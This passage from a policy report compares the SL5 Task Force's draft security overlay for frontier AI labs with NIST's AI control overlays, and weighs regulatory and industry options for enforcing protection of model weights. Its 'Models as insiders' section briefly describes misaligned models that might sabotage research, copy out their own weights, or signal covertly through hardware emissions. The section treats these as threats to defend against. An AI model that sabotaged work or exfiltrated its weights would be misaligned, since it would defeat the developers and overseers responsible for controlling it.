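The task force began with these 43 controls because they take years to prepare. For example, a manufacturer has to design security features into an accelerator before finalizing the chip for production, so a lab that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to request them. Shielded racks for the enclaves also need early planning. The draft calls for racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold in power, over a wide range of frequencies. Other controls cover secure buildings and a staff vetting program.

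The draft's target of a six-month switch to SL5 that labs could make by 2028 or 2029 depends on this early work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* estimates that the switch would take three to six months, and warns that without special effort AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A lab that waited for such models before switching could have them under weaker protection for half a year, even if the buildings and chips were ready.

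### Models as insiders

The task force includes misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, in its threat model and warns that such models might sabotage research or copy their own weights out. The draft contains no measures specific to these models, but the task force expects defenses against states to protect against much of the same behavior.

This is plausible for theft, because a hardware cap on outbound data slows copying no matter who started it. The shielded racks might also help, since the task force worries that an advanced model could send secret messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

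Sabotage by a model is harder to cover. Background interviews and travel notices do not apply to a model, and two-person approval for copying the weights does not stop it from writing subtly wrong research code. The draft confines the experiments that models run to machines with few privileges, which limits the damage but does not make the results trustworthy. The prototype catalogue lists an optional set of controls titled "AI as Insider Threat". It also lists one for labs that distrust their construction companies and two that are still placeholders.

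### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST announced its own project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in the summer of 2025. NIST (2026) plans an introductory volume and four volumes of controls, which together cover five use cases.

| Volume | Subject | Furthest stage by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8605 | Overview and method | Annotated outline |
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline with sample controls |
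| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Concept paper |
| 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Concept paper |
| 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups | Concept paper |

Predictive AI uses past data to forecast an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. NIST's outline covers two examples, a system that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' resumes.

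NIST starts with the attacks in its *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy, the only publication that its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists for the project, and matches them to controls in the catalogue. It then notes which controls an organization on the moderate baseline would already have, and adapts the selected controls to each example. Every sample entry names the attacks it should counter.

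The outline works through 11 controls and lists 48 more for later. For ten of the 11, NIST adds only guidance. For RA-5, which covers scanning for known flaws, NIST fills in the blank for how often to scan: when the system goes into service, "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals the organization chooses.

Some of the guidance deals with problems that AI labs also face. NIST advises giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, so no two share an account. It also warns that a small configuration change can greatly alter what a model does, and asks organizations to analyze a change's effect on the model's behavior as well as on the equipment. This would help an official deciding whether new weights on the same servers need a review.

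So far the project has done much more to protect organizations that use AI than to protect model weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* mentions weights as one component the overlays should cover, but they fit most naturally in the volume for developers, which NIST has not drafted. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, that volume would connect the control catalogue to two existing guides, one on developing AI models securely and one on preventing their misuse. NIST describes the work as "resources pending".

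NIST's starting point may also be too low for a frontier lab. NIST assumes the organization rates its AI system as moderate, whereas RAND expects FedRAMP High at SL4 and more at SL5. NIST has asked for comments on its assumption and may change it.

### One control in both overlays

Both groups adapted control SC-7(10), which requires an organization to prevent unauthorized copying of information out of a system and to test regularly whether its protections work.

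| | NIST's outline for predictive AI | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What might get out | Details of the model and its training data | The weights |
| How | Through ordinary use of the model | Over the network, out of a weight enclave |
| Main defense | Unspecified extra protections, and tests of whether an attacker can draw out training data | A hardware cap on outbound data |
| When it applies | After the model enters service | Whenever an enclave holds the model |
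| How often to test | Depends on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is | The lab decides |

NIST assumes that leaks may matter less during training because ordinary IT methods may prevent them. This is reasonable for a company that screens resumes but wrong for a frontier lab, whose unreleased models are probably the most valuable thing to steal. NIST's version would help a lab defend against customers who study a model's answers, but it adds little protection against a spy who copies a checkpoint. An enclave's cap does little to stop a competitor who learns from the answers.

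Neither group sets an interval for the tests. The Interior Department had such a requirement but never ran the tests, so a firm minimum frequency would be worthwhile in both overlays.

### Whether an overlay is as slow as its catalogue

An overlay on a compliance catalogue could inherit two faults from it, slowness and the habit of treating security as a list to complete.

NIST's project supports the complaint about slowness. In 2025 NIST hoped to publish its first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In its January 2026 outline, NIST moved the date to the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June. As of October 20, 2026, that outline was still the newest document on the project's page. The only later announcement was a name change, made because a September 29 executive order had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial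 intelligence".

NIST aims to finish every volume in 2027, if it has the resources, which would be 16 to 28 months after the August 2025 concept paper. A lab that releases a model every 90 days would release five to nine models in that time.

The delay may have a deeper cause in how NIST decides what to cover. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, a guide to securing AI within the federal framework, says that NIST issues new guidance when new technologies become prevalent. Resume screening is already common, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so their clusters may never be common enough to become a priority for NIST.

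But the catalogue itself does not seem to cause the delay. The SL5 Task Force used the same catalogue and produced a draft 12 months after its founding, though it had fewer people to satisfy than NIST does and published only part of a standard. NIST can also move faster with a different kind of document. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 the three agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction, about five months after a workshop on the subject.

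An overlay copies the government's controls but not its approval process, which causes most of the delay people complain about. Under the SL5 draft, a lab's chief security officer or site manager accredits the secure facilities, so the lab does not wait for a federal official but loses an independent check. The task force lists the value of this self-certification among its open questions.

An overlay can become outdated when its source catalogue changes, as the IRS's rules did when NIST revised the chapter the IRS had copied. The SL5 draft reprints NIST's text word for word, so its maintainers would have to check that text against every new release. This is a modest job for 43 controls, but it would grow once the overlay includes all of Impact Level 6.

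### Whether it keeps the checklist habit

The complaint about checklists is more justified. Ten of the 43 entries, all about suppliers and outside developers, consist mainly of instructions to apply NIST's existing guide to supply-chain risk. A lab could write a policy for each of the ten without learning anything about who might tamper with its accelerators.

The hypothetical cluster A met every control in the ordinary baseline but left a nightly checkpoint on a debugging server. The SL5 draft overlay would close that gap by requiring systems with direct access to the weights to be in an enclave. But an assessor could find the enclave's doors, signatures and bandwidth cap in order and still not learn that the debugging server held a checkpoint. To find it, someone would have to search for copies of the weights as a thief would.

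Defenders of overlays can argue that they are more flexible than checklists because organizations set many of the values themselves. In the SL5 draft, 36 of the 43 controls have at least one blank. The task force fills in at least one value for 19 of them and leaves the other 17 to the lab. Letting the lab choose makes sense for the enclave's bandwidth cap, which depends on the size of the model. But it also lets a lab choose values that are easy to meet, as Microsoft did when it set its own terms for retiring signing keys. Limiting the allowed values would keep most of the flexibility. For example, the task force could require a test for stolen data every three months and let labs test more often.

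The other two defenses are partly right. NIST's catalogue is a proven base for preventing common failures, such as the old passwords and missing patches that let CISA's red team into a federal agency, but its record against state attackers is much less clear. Showing the difference from existing rules is useful to a lab that already follows them, but the lab can't make full use of the comparison until the task force has mapped the rest of the standard. Labs might also adopt only the easy entries and claim to follow the whole overlay. NIST lets organizations borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as suit them, which is fine for voluntary advice but would make such a claim nearly meaningless.

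### Time, place and people

Overlays handle the mismatch in timing best. NIST's value for RA-5 calls for scanning both at set intervals and after significant changes to a model, although someone must still decide which changes are significant. The SL5 draft avoids much of the problem by starting with things that last for years, such as buildings and chip designs, so a standard that takes a year or two to revise can keep up. The rules for fast-changing software are harder, because testing and signing all enclave code could slow a research team more than the ordinary federal rules would.

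The task force got further in specifying locations than NIST's wording might suggest. SC-7(21), a control on isolating parts of a system, leaves a blank for the parts, which the task force filled in with weight enclaves. But the main boundary control also requires the organization to specify how it separates components that the public can reach. The task force wrote "Not applicable" there because its network has none, so the overlay gives no guidance on this for a lab that serves customers from dozens of sites. The task force also found no direct equivalent in the catalogue for rules on constructing secure buildings, so it wrote a separate chapter based on the intelligence agencies' standard.

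An overlay helps least with controls on personnel. One of NIST's controls limits unescorted access to staff with the right credentials, and a security clearance is one of the options. The task force chose that option and defined the clearance as its own highest staff tier. The completed control reads almost as it would in a government facility, so someone who sees only that version could miss how much less a private lab can check about its staff than a government can.

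SA-21 is another control in the catalogue written for a government owner. It requires outside developers to have access suited to their "official government duties", but a private lab's suppliers have no such duties. The draft keeps the wording and assigns those developers a staff tier. Rewording the control would not give the lab access to government records.

### Starting from the attacker or from a blank page

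The alternatives to rewriting a government control list are to start from the attacker's methods, as RAND did, or to write a new AI standard without such a list. The SL5 Task Force did some of each. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a plan to clarify the threat, map the ways an attacker could get in, find the gap between current practice and SL5, and build prototypes to close it. Only the result takes the form of a government control list, and the chapter on buildings and the separate rules on staff tiers are largely new.

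A new standard would not inherit phrases about government duties, and its writers could cover model serving from the start, but much of it would repeat existing rules. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3 — SP 800-53 Coverage* estimates that NIST's catalogue covers, on average, 74.4 percent of each of the 243 requirements in the Cloud Security Alliance's list for AI, and rates the coverage as weak for only two. These percentages are one project's judgments, and the list includes general requirements such as an audit policy, so a standard on model weights alone would probably overlap less. Even so, a lab would pay to rewrite and relearn rules on passwords, logs and patches that its security staff already know.

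An overlay that records which attacks each control counters seems better than either alternative. NIST's outline already does this, while the SL5 draft explains its reasons in prose and does not link its entries to RAND's 38 attack methods. If the task force added those links, a lab could look up a method, such as stealing a poorly protected extra copy of the weights, and see which controls would stop it. The links would also show which methods still need controls in the next version, and which controls counter no listed method and could be considered for removal.

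## Who would set the rules and check them

A list of security controls protects model weights only if labs follow it and somebody competent checks that they do. The SL5 Task Force cannot require anything of a lab, and NIST's catalogue of controls binds only federal agencies and, through contracts, some of their suppliers. A government could order labs to follow such a list, make it a condition of federal business, or let the labs enforce it on one another. Whoever did the checking would have to keep up with clusters whose software changes every month.

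### What labs already have to do

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Each signer names the attackers its security should stop, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. A lab that expected no attack by a state could therefore aim for roughly SL3. Signers also agree to report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

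California's law requires less. Large developers must publish a security framework that covers unreleased weights, but it can leave out the weights of a model already on sale. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require an outside audit. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it results in serious harm, such as a death or injury, so the state might never learn of a theft by an intelligence service that used the model quietly.

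New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team test the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

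The accord deals with what models do. Signers promise, for example, that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments mentions protecting weights from theft, so an auditor could approve a lab's controls without looking at its checkpoint storage. The accord also sets no common testing method or auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one lab's audit may not be comparable with another's. The signers plan to meet regularly to write standards and could add weight security then. But Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, whose companies run clouds that hold other developers' weights, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord.

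### What outsiders know about labs' security

No public body certifies which of RAND's security levels a lab has reached. The most specific outside estimate comes from Thiergart, who said in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few advanced labs might have started on SL4, while others were far behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies, and she leads a task force that aims to raise their security. The estimate is well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a newer one as detailed.

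In 2026 Gekker and colleagues wrote that labs could reach SL3 in about a year, which suggests that at least some had not yet reached it. CSET, a Georgetown University center, describes the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, but does not assess individual labs.

The labs' statements are hard to compare with these estimates. Anthropic's stated aim for its ASL-3 safeguards is close to SL3, except that it excludes some insiders. Google tightened its security after deciding that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). No public authority has confirmed that either company's protections work as described.

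### How other industries enforce security

Mitch and colleagues studied how governments and industry groups get private companies to adopt security measures they would not otherwise pay for. They compared seven American programs, which cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, defense contractors and classified work. One of their tables adds an eighth, FedRAMP. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at labs, and some officials declined to be interviewed because a new administration had just taken over.

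The programs that worked had four elements:

1. Leadership with legal authority, money and expertise
2. Clear security requirements
3. A way to verify that companies meet them
4. Consequences for companies that do not, such as fines, lost contracts or bad publicity

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which program produced the best security, because there is little public data on how often the covered companies are breached. Their evidence is mainly about whether companies followed the rules.

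Companies often failed to follow rules when nobody checked. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own compliance. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors lacked multi-factor login. The health department relied on self-assessment in the early years of the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. When it began auditing, it found that many organizations had no basic safeguards for electronic records.

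Some oversight bodies have had far too few staff. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point stood at 60, or about one for every 17,000 organizations. AI regulators would have an easier task, since a staff of 60 could assign six people to each of ten labs. But they would need people who understand training clusters, and the labs would compete to hire them. Short staffing also slowed FedRAMP approvals so much that some federal agencies used services without them.

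Rules also went out of date. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant. The law behind that program expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce the program. The electricity industry adopted voluntary standards after a 1965 blackout, but some companies ignored them. Congress did not make the standards enforceable until 2005, after a larger blackout in 2003.

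Inspections also depend on the quality of their tools. Researchers who tested the scanners used to check payment card security found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Most programs rarely punish companies, usually giving them time to fix a problem and reserving fines for serious or repeated failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses plants' reports to decide where to send inspectors, so its staff spend the most time at plants where problems recur.

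### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to draw up three programs for AI developers and a fourth option with no program. The ratings in the table are their judgments.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on labs | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High | Quarterly reports, inspections, government penetration tests |
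| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Scans, outside audits, reassessment after major changes |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Scans, outside audits |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low | None |

#### Government-enforced standards

Congress would give an agency in the Commerce Department power over developers, with the strictest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models would have to follow a fixed list of basic controls and achieve certain outcomes, such as keeping state hackers away from the weights, by whatever means they chose. The requirements would correspond only to SL3 and SL4, so the "high" rating does not mean protection from a state's top-priority operations.

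A regulator could, for example, fine a developer $10 million for a critical violation and $5 million a day until it was fixed. To protect smaller companies, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2 percent. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $400 million, which the fines would reach after 78 days. Encrypting the computation at a one-gigawatt training site could cost two or three times that amount every year, so a lab might prefer to pay the fine. The regulator's power to halt training is a stronger threat, because an idle site of that size loses about $580 million in value a month.

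The hypothetical serving cluster described earlier had 36 changes a year, or about nine each quarter. A change would appear in a quarterly report six weeks later on average, if at all. The regulator could tolerate that delay for routine updates, because a lab judged on outcomes does not need permission for each one. The delay would be much worse if a new script were copying checkpoints to a poorly protected server every night.

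Regulators could see such mistakes sooner by requiring live evidence from automated checks, as FedRAMP 20x does, or by placing inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants full time. An AI regulator could afford to do the same because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and an inspector who talked to engineers every day might hear of a risky shortcut that would not appear in any report. Of the four options, this one has the best chance of keeping up, but only if Congress pays for enough skilled staff.

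#### Authorization for federal use

Under this option, the White House budget office would set the policy and FedRAMP would approve developers that want federal customers. Assessors would examine the developer's own environment as well as the cloud. This would close a gap in the present system, which lets a lab sell a model through an approved cloud without applying the same controls to the cluster where it trains the model.

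The required security would depend on the government's data. Models handling ordinary personnel records would need SL1 to SL3, those handling law enforcement data would need SL4, and those handling Secret or Top Secret data would need SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was impossible, and the SL5 Task Force does not expect labs to be able to reach it before 2028. If the rule applied today, it would probably keep every frontier model off the classified networks that eight companies agreed to supply in May 2026. The government would then have to give up the models or relax the rule. Mitch and colleagues recognize the underlying problem that developers can avoid strict requirements by declining federal work.

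An authorization might last two years, during which the hypothetical cluster would change 72 times, so developers would need a new assessment after each major update. With four new models a year and 90 days for each assessment, one team of assessors would spend the whole year on a single lab. Regular vulnerability scans would continue between assessments, but they mostly find missing patches and would not reveal a misplaced copy of the weights. This option would keep pace only if assessors could reuse most of their earlier work and examine just what had changed.

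#### Industry certification

Under self-regulation, the labs would form their own organization, with committees to write standards, accredit auditors and settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept audits, and the organization could publicly revoke their certificates. Engineers who run clusters could revise the standards faster than a federal agency could, and companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them.

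The weakness of this approach is that a lab that refused certification could go on training and selling models, whereas a shop that breaks the payment card rules risks losing the ability to take cards. Members would also have a reason to keep the standards easy, since strict ones might drive labs out. The grid's industry-written standards did not cover everything in NIST's leading guidance, according to a GAO review that Mitch and colleagues cite.

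Members would have to report significant changes to their models promptly, and a report could trigger another audit. This process could work quickly, but the reporting duty in the outline covers only changes to the model. A lab might therefore not report a change to the cluster, such as a new route out of the network, and the auditors would learn of it only at the next periodic review.

#### Voluntary collaboration

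Without a program, labs would have no outside checker to keep pace with them. A lab could still hire auditors, as signers of the White House accord have promised to do, but it would choose what they examined and how often. The main benefit of a program would come from what the government can offer that labs cannot easily buy.

### What the government can offer without a program

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security. Such a strategy means convincing other states that they would face consequences for stealing or sabotaging models, which no company can do for itself. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Only that and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents were in the top ten on both lists.

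Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a security company that sells red-teaming and audits to labs and governments, and two of them own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop in which 14 experts scored the priorities. The paper discloses that its recommendations on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships match what Irregular sells. A fourth author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The paper does not list information sharing among the recommendations that match its authors' businesses, so the high rank of that priority is less open to doubt.

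#### Threat intelligence

Labs can get many technical details, such as the internet addresses attackers use, from private companies. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many of these details and too little about which states are targeting labs and how hard. Executives need information about those threats to decide whether SL3 is enough. Others complained that too many agencies offer help, so RAND suggests one lead agency.

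1. Intelligence agencies learn of a phishing campaign against AI labs and write a version of the warning that leaves out their secret sources.
2. The lead agency passes the warning to the labs' security teams.
3. The labs search their systems and report what they find, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the labs' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies. Labs that found signs of an attack receive more detail.

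Threat intelligence from government agencies stays useful when a cluster changes, because it describes the attacker. But it can overwhelm a small security team, and companies have neglected similar sharing schemes before. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, only 17 percent of respondents called their industry's information-sharing group their main source of threat intelligence. CSET suggests that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies could still teach labs what they have learned from running secure facilities.

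#### Staff checks

As an alternative to clearances, a lab could submit the names of people applying for sensitive jobs, and an agency would check them against security databases and tell the lab only whether each person passed. This could work for foreign researchers. Chemical plants used to have to check staff against the terrorist watchlist, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But the databases can be wrong, and a researcher who failed might have no way to find out why. A check at hiring would probably miss an employee who became disloyal later, so the agency would need to repeat it.

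#### Red-team tests

The NSA already tests defense contractors' networks for free, and CISA offers free tests to private organizations. Some government red teams use classified intelligence to imitate particular states, which a commercial team cannot do. Government tests can also last longer. CISA's 2023 operation against a federal agency took about eight months, while commercial tests usually take two or three months. But the hypothetical cluster would change about 24 times in eight months, so some findings would be out of date.

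Military red teams also struggle to keep staff and cannot meet existing demand, and CISA's red team lost people in 2025. Labs may hesitate to let government hackers near their most valuable secrets, partly because the findings could attract regulators. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which government attackers work openly with the lab's defenders. A lab could repeat a short purple-team exercise after each major change to the cluster and save long secret tests for parts that change slowly, such as the building and the checks on staff.
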